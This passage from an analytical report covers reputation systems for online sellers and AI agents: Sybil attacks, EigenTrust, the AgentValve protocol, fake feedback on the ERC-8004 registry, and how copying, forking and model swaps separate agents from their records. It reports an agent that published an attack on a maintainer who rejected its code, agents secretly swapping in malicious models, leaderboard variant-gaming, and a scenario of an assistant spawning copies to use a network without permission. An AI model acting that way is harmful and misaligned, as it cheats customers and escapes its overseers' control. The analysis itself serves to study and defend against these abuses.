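These numbers are rough. The first two experiments used different students, and the third had only three groups under the praise rule and two under the complaints rule. The statistical tests also treat students as independent, although members of a group influenced one another. Still, the lower honesty under free names agrees with Wibral's result. The third experiment helps explain why honesty didn't fall further, since sellers drop bad records but keep good ones.

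### Why marketplaces survive cheap names

Marketplaces probably work less well than their ratings suggest. Sellers on eBay received negative ratings in only about 1% of sales, according to a study that Resnick and colleagues cite, but Wibral cites an estimate that up to 21% of buyers were mildly or very dissatisfied. Many dissatisfied buyers may keep quiet because they fear a bad rating in return. Sales data also leave out the trades that distrust prevents. In a 2004 European Commission survey, 21% of people in the European Union's then 15 member countries said they avoided buying online because they didn't trust the internet.

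Even so, a great deal of trade is honest, and dues explain only part of it. Buyers paid newcomers less, or trusted them less, in the postcard study and in both of Wibral's games. But the eBay discount was small compared with what a cheat could take, and in Bonn the cheats came out ahead. Dues may discourage sellers who are nearly indifferent about whitewashing, but they can't be what keeps most sellers honest.

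Some people are honest even when they have nothing to gain. Of the 34 sellers who received money in the last round of Wibral's experiment, 11 gave buyers a return of 50% or more, although no later buyer would see their ratings. Güth and Kliemt (2004) argue that eBay relied more on community feeling and people's own motivation than on reputation scores. That may well be true of the ratings themselves, since about half of eBay's buyers left feedback without gaining anything by it.

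However, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) conclude from the experiments in *Trust among Internet Traders* that sellers' own wish to be trustworthy isn't enough to sustain a market without a feedback system. In Yamagishi and Matsuda's anonymous market, buyers couldn't tell good items from bad ones, about a third of items went unsold, and the researchers estimated that a completely honest seller would have lost money. Ratings let buyers identify honest sellers, who can then go on trading at a profit and have a reason to keep their names. Buyers can give most of their business to names with long good records, leaving cheats with buyers willing to try a stranger.

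This combination fits the data best, but it depends on having enough honest sellers to begin with. The wide differences between Wibral's sessions suggest that their number can matter a lot. The presence of honest sellers is also the part least likely to carry over to AI agents, because whether a program behaves well when nothing is at stake depends on its training and instructions, and its controller can copy a dishonest program as easily as an honest one.

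Platform guarantees and payment checks are harder to judge, because none of these experiments varied them. eBay's early growth can't have depended on them, because at the time of the postcard experiment buyers normally paid first, few used an escrow service to hold the money until the goods arrived, and eBay did little to punish sellers with bad ratings unless it suspected fraud. A guarantee makes buyers more willing to try a new seller, but also weakens their reason to charge him dues. Unless the platform can recover the refund from a seller who cheats, he keeps his gain and the platform pays for it.

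If a platform pays sellers only through bank accounts in their own names, it can connect a seller's accounts even when buyers can't, and a new username no longer gives him a fresh start. Students in the Bonn and Japan experiments could start again with a click, so the results probably overstate how often sellers would change names on a platform that checks bank accounts this way.

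## Many names under one controller: Sybil attacks and invented records

The students in Wibral's experiments and in Yamagishi and Matsuda's could change their names, but each held only one at a time. A Sybil attacker holds many at once, so a buyer who reads twenty good reviews can't tell whether twenty customers wrote them or the seller wrote them all.

### Why strangers can't prove that they are separate

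Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that there is no practical way to stop one party from posing as many unless someone trusted vouches for who is who. He considered networks that keep copies of a file on several computers so that no single dishonest machine can destroy it. The copies give no protection if one machine holds them all under different names. Each computer knows the others only through their messages, so it needs some way to establish that two names belong to two different parties.

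The only direct test of whether names belong to separate parties is a task that one party couldn't do alone. Suppose a puzzle must be solved for each name within a minute, and each puzzle takes an ordinary computer the full minute. A party with 50 times the computing power can solve 50 puzzles and get 50 names. The tester also has to challenge all the names at the same moment. Otherwise even an ordinary computer can solve the puzzles one after another and collect as many names as it likes.

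Letting accepted names vouch for new ones doesn't help much. If a newcomer needs five vouchers, an attacker with five accepted names can vouch for any number of others. Honest vouchers can be fooled too. If 100 honest parties test newcomers at different times, an attacker with one ordinary computer can present one name to five of them, another name to the next five, and so on until he has 20 names, each with five honest vouchers.

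Douceur concludes that a network without an authority is safe only if all parties have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all names at the same time, and more parties must vouch for a newcomer than there are dishonest parties. He thinks no large network can meet these conditions. Equal resources look even less likely among AI agents, since one controller may have a laptop and another a data centre.

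Some systems rely on an authority without making it obvious. One storage network that Douceur discusses named each computer partly by its internet address, so it depended on the organisation that hands out addresses. He warned that a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would undo much of this protection, even though the storage network itself had not changed. Explicit authorities also have to limit each party to one certificate. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* treats trusted certification as the only complete solution, but points out that Douceur gives no method for enforcing that limit, which in practice takes manual or in-person checks.

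### Scores that treat every name alike

Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that if a marketplace does not know who is behind each name, no formula that treats all names alike can use the pattern of ratings alone to discount invented praise. Traupman calls the scores from such formulas symmetric, meaning that they stay the same if the names are relabelled.

An attacker can copy the whole market. Suppose 100 traders have rated one another and Ann has the best score. The attacker creates 100 names and has them rate one another exactly as the real traders did. The real market and the copy have the same pattern of ratings, so a symmetric formula has to give Ann's double the same score as Ann, and the attacker can trade under that name. The only symmetric formulas immune to this attack give everybody the same score, which makes them useless. Requiring a purchase before each rating doesn't help much,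 because the attacker can buy from himself and lose only the fees.

A score can resist this kind of copying only if it starts from particular parties. If trust begins with parties the buyer already knows and passes along links from them, a copied market with no links to the real one receives none of it. According to *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Cheng and Friedman also showed that certain asymmetric scores are Sybil-proof, meaning nobody can gain by inventing names.

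Passing trust along links creates another problem in networks where members earn credit by working for one another and can use it to get work in return. A member with a good record could vouch for names he has invented, and each of them could then take free work. Seuken and Parkes (2011) argued that systems meeting three requirements can't prevent Sybil attacks with a large payoff. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* finds that this result no longer holds once the benefit of an attack is defined more strictly, and proposes a minimal set of requirements for resisting such attacks.

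### Starting from parties already known

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, applied the idea to file-sharing networks, where some users were passing off fake files as real ones. Each user counts her satisfactory downloads from every other user and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, with negative totals set to zero. She then divides the results by their sum, so that her ratings add up to one. Without that step, a dishonest user could give a friend an arbitrarily high rating.

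The score itself comes from an imaginary visitor who moves from user to user. At each user, he picks the next one in proportion to the trust this user has handed out. Now and then he jumps back to one of a few users whom the designers trusted from the start, such as the founders of the network. A user's score is the share of time the visitor spends with her. In symbols,

t = (1 − a) Cᵀt + a p,

where t lists the scores, C holds the shares of trust that users give one another, p spreads one unit of trust over the users trusted from the start, and a is the probability of jumping back.

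Suppose Ann is trusted from the start and has dealt only with Bob. Bob gives nine-tenths of his trust to Ann and one-tenth to Max, who once sent him a good file. Let a be 20%. If Max has rated nobody, the formula treats him as trusting Ann, and his score is 3.4%. Max then invents some raters, puts all his trust in them and has them put all theirs in him.

| | No invented raters | One | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
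| Users who praise Max | 1 | 2 | 10,001 |
| Max's EigenTrust score | 3.4% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Score of all Max's names together | 3.4% | 15.1% | 15.1% |

Max can more than double his score by inventing one rater, so EigenTrust isn't Sybil-proof. Inventing more raters doesn't raise his score further, because the visitor can reach Max's names only through Bob. If the visitor never jumped back to Ann, he would eventually follow Bob's link to Max and stay among Max's names forever, giving them all the trust in the network.

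With a at 20%, Max's names together can get at most four times the trust that reaches them from outside. Raising a to 50% would lower the limit to the same amount as the outside trust, but scores would depend more on who was trusted at the start and less on users' experience.

Kamvar and colleagues report that in simulations the method greatly reduced unsatisfactory downloads, even when up to 70% of users were colluding. They stress that the method depends on keeping attackers out of the group trusted from the start, and suggest keeping that group very small. The algorithm therefore relies on a small authority. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) see a general trade-off between resisting Sybil attacks, working without a central authority, and judging many kinds of contribution with one system.

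### Limiting how much buyers can lose

EigenTrust ranks users against one another, but its scores don't measure how much money a buyer can safely risk. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment protocol for AI agents that sets such a limit. Each link in the network has a capacity, in money, that represents how far one agent trusts another. A buyer can pay a seller only if a route of links from the buyer to the seller has enough free capacity. The money goes straight to the seller, but the protocol reserves the same amount of capacity along the route until the buyer reports how the deal went.

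In their example, an attacker controls one main agent and four invented ones. Only two links, each with a capacity of 10, lead from honest agents to these five. The attacker's agents can extend 1,000 to one another, but every payment from an honest agent has to cross one of the two links, so honest agents can't have more than 20 at risk at once.

Suppose one honest agent pays an invented seller 8 over the first link, and another pays 8 over the second. Each link has 2 left, so a third payment of 8 can't go through, however many new names the attacker offers. If both buyers complain, the protocol destroys the reserved capacity, and the attacker can take at most 4 more. If they are satisfied, the capacity becomes free and each buyer gets a direct link to the seller worth the 8 she paid.

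Zhang and colleagues tested the AgentValve protocol on a network built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, adding up to 10,000 invented agents behind a fixed set of links. Under two simpler rules, one that counted good reports and one that added up the reported value of deals, the money at risk grew in proportion to the number of invented agents. Under AgentValve it stayed the same. This follows from a theorem in the paper, so the test mostly confirms that the protocol works as designed.

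It is less clear how much honest trade the protocol would block. The network had 1,055 agents but only 1,628 links, and 44 of 100 sample payments were impossible over any combination of routes. Even with generous limits on the length and number of routes, the protocol let through only 50 of the 100. Nearly all payments went through in much denser artificial networks, so the protocol may suit a mature market better than a new one. Newcomers are a particular problem because nobody has a link to them yet. A new seller can buy capacity from one of the agents trusted from the start by paying a non-refundable fee equal to that capacity, so an attacker gains nothing by dividing the fee among fifty invented sellers.

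The limit also applies only at a given moment. A seller who delivers honestly on ten payments of 5 gains 50 in capacity and can then steal 50 more. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline for feedback, the protocol frees the capacity and the seller can cheat over the same links again. AgentValve stops an attacker from gaining capacity with invented customers, but the attacker can still earn it from real ones and then cheat them.

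### A registry where almost anyone can rate an agent

ERC-8004, the registry standard for AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, does not designate any trusted party as a starting point. It defines three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number, held as a token that the owner can transfer, and points to a file that describes the agent and lists its services. The Reputation Registry stores feedback as a number, two free-text tags that explain what the number measures, and optionally a pointer to further evidence. The Validation Registry is for independent checks of agents' work, such as running a task again or producing a cryptographic proof.

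*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the main study of how people use these registries. The researchers collected every registration and every piece of feedback on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They also collected the files the entries pointed to, and records of the fees users paid and of payments made through x402, a system that lets programs pay for online services. They found no Validation Registry operating on any of the three blockchains.

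| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Pieces of feedback | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
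| Share of these left with no feedback without the flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median fee for one piece of feedback | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are little more than reserved numbers. More than half of those on Ethereum, and 37% on Base, have no file. Xiong and colleagues call the services in the second row live, but they checked only that the file loaded and listed a service, so the share of agents that would answer a request may be even lower. On BNB Smart Chain, most files are valid but few list a service. Most agents there share one description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", which the researchers found on 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on that blockchain.

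Many registrations under one controller are not necessarily an attack. One account associated with Nookplot, a platform on Base, received 6,975 agent tokens and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses. But registration totals are a poor measure of how many independent agents exist.

Registration has continued at a fast pace since then. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated, counts 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains up to 1 September 2026, and Zhang and colleagues cite more than 550,000 by October. Neither total is directly comparable with the 173,473 on three blockchains in May, and the newer registrations may include a different share of working agents.

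### What it costs to move a score

The Reputation Registry doesn't give agents an official score. It does offer a function that averages the feedback from whichever reviewers the caller selects, and that average is easy to manipulate because feedback can be almost any number. An agent with n ratings that average m will have an average of τ after one more rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 pieces of feedback averaging 99.9. A single entry of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. The average can also become meaningless without malice. On Base, 730 of the 764 entries above 100 were revenue figures, and a plain average mixes these with ratings out of 100.

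Suppose the registry capped ratings at 100. An attacker would then need several top ratings instead of one absurd one. After k of them, the average is (nm + 100k)/(n + k), so raising it to τ takes

k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

top ratings, rounded up to a whole number. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four more of 100 to reach 90, which would cost about one cent on Base. With 4,000 honest ratings it would need 4,000 fakes, and those would still cost only about $11. For the ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each blockchain needed just one top rating to reach 90, and that between 68% and 88% of agents needed no more than five.

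The researchers recommend using the median, or middle rating, instead of the average, because it resists single extreme values. An attacker would then have to supply about half of all ratings. That is difficult when an agent has thousands of customers, but agents on Base had about four ratings each, so five fake ratings would usually be enough.

To judge whether such attacks are worthwhile, the researchers compared their cost with what agents earn. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received $0.70, or 259 times the fee for one rating. Past income is only a rough guide to what a cheat could steal, and it leaves out payments through shared wallets or escrow. But the fee is so low that a better estimate would be unlikely to change the conclusion that attacks can be worthwhile.

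Reviewers don't need to have been customers. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain came without any proof of payment or link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever paid anyone with the type of payment that x402 uses. Feedback that claimed a proof of payment was no more trustworthy, because nobody checks the claim. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of this feedback, the same share as for feedback with no evidence.

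### How reliable the Sybil flags are

A new blockchain wallet usually can't pay fees until somebody sends it money. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back through the wallets that first funded it, and grouped reviewers whose funds came from the same source. Someone who sets up fifty wallets may well fund them all from one place, but two strangers who buy their first coins from the same exchange may also share a source. The researchers left out funders that were smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). They describe no exception for exchanges, and report no test of their method on reviewers whose controllers were known.

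The method also misses some obvious groups. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets did nothing afterwards. A careful attacker could avoid the flag by funding each wallet from a different source.

The behaviour of the largest groups makes coincidence unlikely. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with a common funder wrote nearly three-quarters of all feedback, 21,863 pieces about 312 agents, and gave a score of 70 in 73% of them. On Ethereum, nine wallets with a common funder rated three agents 90 times, mostly at 100. These patterns are much stronger evidence that one controller was behind each group than a shared funder alone would be for a pair of reviewers.

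Some of these groups may not have been trying to inflate scores. Among agents with feedback from both flagged and other reviewers, the flagged feedback raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and made almost no difference on Base. Flagged reviewers on Base had also rated 98.5% of the rated agents that had no description file, and it is hard to see who would pay to promote those. Some of this feedback may come from programs that rate every agent they find.

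The percentages of Sybils could therefore be too high or too low. But the fees and the lack of evidence behind the feedback don't depend on the flags, and they are reason enough not to rely on a plain average of all ratings.

### What the designers intended

The specification's designers don't recommend that plain average either. According to Xiong and colleagues, the specification warns that unfiltered scores are open to Sybil attacks and requires anyone requesting an average to name the reviewers to include. The designers left the meaning of the tags open so that developers could record anything from response times to revenue, and they expected other services to filter reviewers and calculate scores outside the blockchain. Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team behind the proposal and revised the paper after hearing back.

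Cheng and Friedman's result supports the registry's decision to leave the choice of reviewers to the buyer, because no registry that treats all reviewers alike can produce a Sybil-proof score. But Xiong and colleagues found that services for judging reviewers had not yet emerged. Helixa, a company that calculates its own score for agents on Base, shows that such services are possible, but only its users benefit. The registry's only built-in protection is that an agent's owner and authorised operators can't rate it, and an owner can get round that by opening another wallet.

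Xiong and colleagues suggest accepting feedback only with proof of a real payment, counting reviewers with the same funder as one, and making influence more expensive as the value at stake rises. Proof of payment would exclude reviewers who never dealt with the agent, but someone who controls both the reviewer and the agent can pay himself. Grouping by funder would catch careless attackers, but it could also count honest customers of the same exchange as one reviewer. A buyer who already knows some honest reviewers can avoid both problems by reading only their reviews. A new buyer has to rely on someone else's list of honest reviewers, and whoever keeps that list becomes the trusted authority that Douceur thought such systems would need.

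## Copies, forks and new versions of AI agents

Even if every review of an AI agent comes from a real customer, the reviews may describe a different model, an earlier set of instructions or a copy that is no longer running. Reviews of a human seller describe the same person the buyer will deal with. An agent's controller can duplicate it, split it or replace its parts while keeping its name, or change the name and keep everything else.

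Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues (2026), in *ARMS*, propose reputation scores for the people and programs that contribute code to open-source projects. When the contributor is an agent, they want the system to distinguish the model family, the deployed version of that model, the wrapper (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions) and the operator (the controller). Otherwise, a careful operator may get a bad record because of a risky wrapper someone else wrote, or several versions of a fast-changing agent may share one record as if they were a single stable party.

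Kalu and colleagues discuss a case from February 2026 in which a coding agent built on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, submitted a poor change to an open-source project. When the maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking the maintainer by name. If the operator's instructions caused this, there is no reason to suspect other OpenClaw agents. If the model caused it, every agent that uses the model is suspect. A complaint against the agent's account doesn't show which of these was the cause. Kalu and colleagues' system is still a design, with planned experiments but no results, so nobody knows yet how well maintainers could distinguish such causes in practice.

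Five operations can separate an agent from its record. They differ in what the old record still predicts, which matters for screening, and in who is hurt when the record is lost, which matters for sanctioning.

| Operation | What the old record still predicts | Whom its loss hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Re-registering under a new name | Almost everything, if customers can find it | The controller, if starting again is costly |
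| Running identical copies | How every copy will do similar jobs | The controller, but only once, however many copies cheat |
| Forking | Conduct at the time of the split, and less after each change | Everyone who still trades on the record |
| Changing the model | The controller's habits, but little about the new model | The controller, even if the model's provider made the change |
| Changing instructions, tools or memory | What the model can do, but less about what it will do | The controller, even if someone else made the change |

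### A new name for the same agent

Re-registering gives an agent a new identifier but leaves its weights, instructions and memory unchanged. Its old record may therefore predict its conduct better than a person's record would predict theirs, since a person might have learned from being caught. But customers can't use the old record unless they know that both names belong to the same agent.

The *reset cost* is everything the controller loses or pays by starting again. Gatta and colleagues divide it into the future trade that the old reputation would have brought in and the direct cost of getting back into business. It can stay high even if a new identifier is nearly free, because the agent has to win its customers back.

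Honest agents can lose their names too, for example when a controller loses the key to a registration. The agent can then no longer use its good record and has to accept the worse treatment newcomers get until it builds a new one.

### Many copies under one name

Copying makes an agent easier to screen. Suppose a thousand instances of an agent have each done one job, and 20 of the jobs went wrong. If the instances are identical, all thousand jobs are evidence about one policy, meaning one way of turning requests into actions. The failure rate is then probably between 1% and 3%, and this estimate also applies to an instance that started a second ago. If a thousand temporary workers from an agency had each done one job, the results would show the average quality of the agency's staff, but very little about the worker who turns up tomorrow.

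The estimate only holds for similar jobs, and identical copies share their weaknesses. Kalu and colleagues cite studies in which code-writing models recommended software packages that didn't exist. An attacker can publish a harmful package under such a name, and every copy may install it. Agents with other names that use the same model may install it too. A customer who hires three copies to check one another's work may therefore gain little.

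Copying can make sanctioning much weaker. In the running example, a seller earns 10 a round honestly or 50 in a single round by cheating, and honest trade is worth 100 in total. Suppose the seller is an agent and its controller runs three copies under one name. The copies attract no extra honest trade, so they earn 10 a round between them, and honesty is still worth 100. But each copy can accept a prepayment of 50 in the same round and deliver nothing. The controller collects 150 before the first complaint appears and loses a record worth 100. (These sums are an illustration built on the running example, not a published result.)

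| Copies that can cheat in the same round | Gain from cheating | Weight on the next round needed to keep the controller honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 150 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.98 |

Dues of six rounds without earnings were enough to deter a single seller from cheating, but no dues can deter a controller with three copies, because cheating with them brings in more than a lifetime of honest trade, even if the controller can never trade again.

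The calculation assumes that customers can't see the pending prepayments to other copies. Each customer risks 50 on the agent's good record without knowing that two others are doing the same. If pending prepayments were public, the second customer could wait until the first had received her goods. The AgentValve protocol from Zhang and colleagues would also limit the total prepaid, since every pending payment uses up capacity on the routes to the agent, whichever copy takes the money.

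The result also assumes that copying doesn't increase honest trade. If each copy brought in its own 10 a round, honesty would be worth 300 and cheating would still be worth 150, so the controller would do better to be honest. Copies are dangerous when they increase the trust others offer faster than they increase honest trade.

A controller who plans to cheat can attract customers with low prices, because he won't pay to supply anything. If honest work costs 40, his copies can offer it at 40, undercut every honest rival and still collect 120 from three orders. Jin and Kato observed eBay sellers of baseball cards doing much the same. With software, the controller can start as many copies as he likes and place each in a different market, so that no customer notices a suspicious number of open orders.

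### Forks

A *fork* is a copy that shares an agent's past and then changes separately. Identical copies can become forks without anyone planning it, because each may store notes about its own customers.

Forks are hard to tell apart by name. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* points out that if someone copies an agent's folder to two servers, both servers hold the same identifier. In the system it describes, the old server refuses to run the agent after a handover, and the new server gives the agent a higher sequence number so that parts of the system can reject commands from an outdated copy. But these protections only work on copies that respect them. If a thief has a copy and working credentials, the services that accept those credentials have to block the thief.

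The record a fork inherits describes it well on the day of the split and less well after each change. How well a shared record deters cheating depends on who runs the forks. Suppose three controllers each run one fork, and all three forks share a record that brings in future honest trade worth 100, split equally. A controller who cheats alone gains 50 and loses his share, worth 33, while the other two lose the remaining 67. Each controller therefore has a reason to cheat even if the others are honest.

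Separate records create a different problem. Suppose one controller runs all three forks, each keeps its own copy of the good record, and complaints about one don't affect the others. He can cheat with two forks for 50 each while the third continues the honest trade worth 100, so he makes 200 instead of 100. Whether forks share a record or keep separate ones, a market needs rules about what they inherit.

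### A different model behind the same name

A controller can also keep an agent's name and history while replacing the model that decides what it does. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* describes a working agent that switched from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The software around the model also changed. The paper reports that the agent's identity file, its memories and the numbers of its 22 past tasks survived intact, but doesn't claim that the agent behaved the same afterwards.

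Customers may have no way to notice when an agent switches models. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a blockchain agent by five elements, including an identifier and a separate reference to its model, which may be opaque. Checking the identifier then reveals nothing about the model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* describes the obvious attack, in which an agent earns a high reputation and then secretly runs a malicious model under the same identifier.

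A controller might also switch to a cheaper model just to save money. In either case, past successes hide the change for a while. Suppose the old model completed 99% of 900 jobs and the new one completes 80% of the next 100. The agent's overall score is still 97%, although it now fails one job in five.

If the controller changed the model himself, sanctioning still works, because he loses trade as complaints come in. But often the model's provider makes the change. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers revise model weights, safety policies and the servers that run the models without changing the address that customers' programs call. An agent that relies on the service may then make more mistakes, refuse requests it used to accept or produce output that other programs can't read. Its controller loses customers because of a decision he didn't make and may not know about.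 The provider may lose little, since customers complain about the agent.

The paper suggests that controllers test each update and block it if the agent falls below set standards. That only works if the provider lets them keep using the old version in the meantime.

### How much conduct shifts under a stable name

Evidence that a model's behaviour can change under the same name goes back several years. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews it, starting with Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. More recently, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The provider can point that name at a newer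 version at any time, so the name doesn't identify a fixed model.

A dated model name suggests a fixed version, so a change under one would be more surprising. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports one possible case. The study measured how strongly GPT-4o, acting as an evaluator, influenced agents that adapt themselves. In May 2026 the effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs. In June, the same procedure with the same dated model name gave exactly zero in all eight. The paper concludes that only a silent update could plausibly explain this. But this is a single case, and a fault elsewhere in the set-up could also have produced exactly zero in every run.

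*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 services from ten providers every hour for over four months, looking for shifts in the probabilities each model gave to a single piece of text. Across the nine providers with reported rates, it found 37 likely changes in about 43 years of combined tracking, or slightly less than one a year per service. The rate was 2.2 a year at Fireworks, which hosts other developers' models, and zero across 19 OpenAI services. OpenAI's result makes the GPT-4o case look unusual, though the tracking ended before that case occurred.

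These figures leave out changes that providers announce. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine providers disclose about their models. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten releases. Its release notes list them, but a record kept under that one name would mix all ten. All nine providers also offer names for particular versions, but only two publish which version each general name currently points to. None lets outsiders confirm that the model answering them is the one in its published safety tests.

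Even the same version of a model can differ between hosts. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default for GPT-5 models in a way that OpenAI's own service doesn't. Together AI, which hosts open models, discloses the numerical precision at which it runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, while its competitor Groq doesn't. Lower precision makes a model cheaper to run but can change its answers.

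Another host, Replicate, identifies each deployed model by a code calculated from its contents, so it is technically possible to have a name that can't be silently moved to a different model. One person did the study's scoring and a second researcher checked the evidence. The study measures disclosure, not how often models change.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

A company can also choose among versions before any of them has a public record. Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, shows users two anonymous answers, asks which is better and ranks models by the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could test unreleased variants there privately and publish only the best one's score. It identified 27 variants that Meta tested privately in the run-up to Llama 4. This resembles whitewashing in advance, because the company can drop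 variants with poor records before putting its name to them.

Picking the highest of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good, because some score higher by chance. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The paper's simulations suggest larger gains, but its figures conflict. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and another gives about 50 points from testing twenty.

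LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It argues that the simulated gains depend on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fades as new users vote. The error ranges of the two identical copies overlapped, so their scores differed by no more than ordinary noise. It also says that a policy published in March 2024 let any provider test as many variants as capacity allowed. LMArena promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in if a provider had tested more than ten variants at once.

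LMArena is probably right that 100 points is too high for luck alone. Each copy's score had an error range of about plus or minus 20 points, and the best of 27 such scores would be about 20 points too high on average. Fresh votes would then reduce that error. But the overlapping error ranges don't answer the objection, because a company that tests many variants is exploiting that noise. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, though that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

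The programmer Simon Willison was unconvinced by LMArena's first replies, which he said skipped the most interesting point, that companies could quietly discard low scores (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). He wanted the leaderboard to show how many variants a company had tried and how the rest had scored.

He also recalled that the Llama 4 model that topped the leaderboard was not the one Meta released. This is worse than an inflated score because, in Kalu and colleagues' terms, the record belonged to one deployed version and customers got another that shared only its model family.

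### New instructions, tools and memories

A controller can change how an agent behaves without changing its model. Replacing "refund any late order" with "refuse refunds unless the customer complains twice" takes seconds, and a test that identifies the model wouldn't detect the change. Abraham and Bucknall list many other parts of a deployed system that can change, including its safety filters, document sources, tools and request routing. They observe that current rules on AI apply mainly to the model.

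After such a change, the old record still shows what the model can do, such as write working code or read an invoice. It is a much weaker guide to behavior that depends on the instructions, and a buyer worried about being cheated cares mostly about that behavior.

Some agents also change without anyone editing them, by building up a library of skills from their own experience and using it in later work. *Governable Individuals* (2026), on robots and other physical agents that keep learning, notes that a registered name then "outlives the substrate it named".

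The controller bears the loss of the record even if a toolmaker changed a tool or an attacker planted false notes in the agent's memory. This gives him a reason to choose tools carefully and protect the memory, but it can also penalize him when he has taken every reasonable precaution.

A controller or a marketplace could measure how much an update has changed an agent. *RADE* (2026) proposes running the old and new versions on the same requests and counting how often they make different decisions, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. In symbols,

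D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

where x is a request and g is the decision that each version makes. If 30 of 1,000 test requests lead to different decisions, D is 3%. That might be no change at all, since Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that a single version disagreed with itself when asked again, at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

The measure also misses changes within a type of decision. If both versions answer a question but the new version gets it wrong, D doesn't rise. A low value also gives little assurance to a customer with a large deposit at stake, because the new version can match the old one on 999 small orders and steal the one large payment.

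### Which unit should carry the record

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity connects an AI's actions to a responsible human, and "thick" identity separates AI agents from one another as units with stable, coherent goals.

The argument for attaching the record to the human controller is that he stays the same through all five operations. If complaints go on his record, he can't escape them by copying, forking or updating his agent. He also usually picks the model and writes the instructions. Some legal scholars think only the human level matters. Arbel and colleagues cite Jack Balkin, who thinks the key question is how the law should divide rights and duties among human beings.

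Arbel and colleagues accept that thin identity is necessary but argue that it isn't enough. A controller may be out of the law's reach or have no money to lose, and even a careful one can't foresee or supervise every decision of a capable agent. They compare the agent to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. It would be perverse, they say, if the law could punish only Wal-Mart, when the employee knows his own plans and can choose not to carry them out. They argue that an AI that pursues goals can likewise be deterred by penalties that get in the way of those goals, whether or not it is conscious, as long as the penalties fall on the right AI.

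Assigning responsibility is difficult when nobody can say how many AIs are involved. Arbel and colleagues open their article with a story set in 2030, in which a home assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection. The copies consult agents based on other companies' models, and the household ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. An agent claiming to be a particular build of Claude approved one of the connections, but nobody admits to running it. The copies might count as one agent because they began identical, or as many because each has its own task and memory. Arbel and colleagues would count AIs with shared goals as one agent, though outsiders can't easily observe those goals. They hope that AIs would form such groups themselves if they could run companies that own property, since they would then have a reason to share control only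 with AIs that share their goals.

The disagreement depends largely on whether agents take their own records into account. If DeBardeleben is right that most deployed systems don't, the threat of a bad record can deter only the controller. The argument for thick identity gets stronger as agents pursue their own goals for longer with less supervision.

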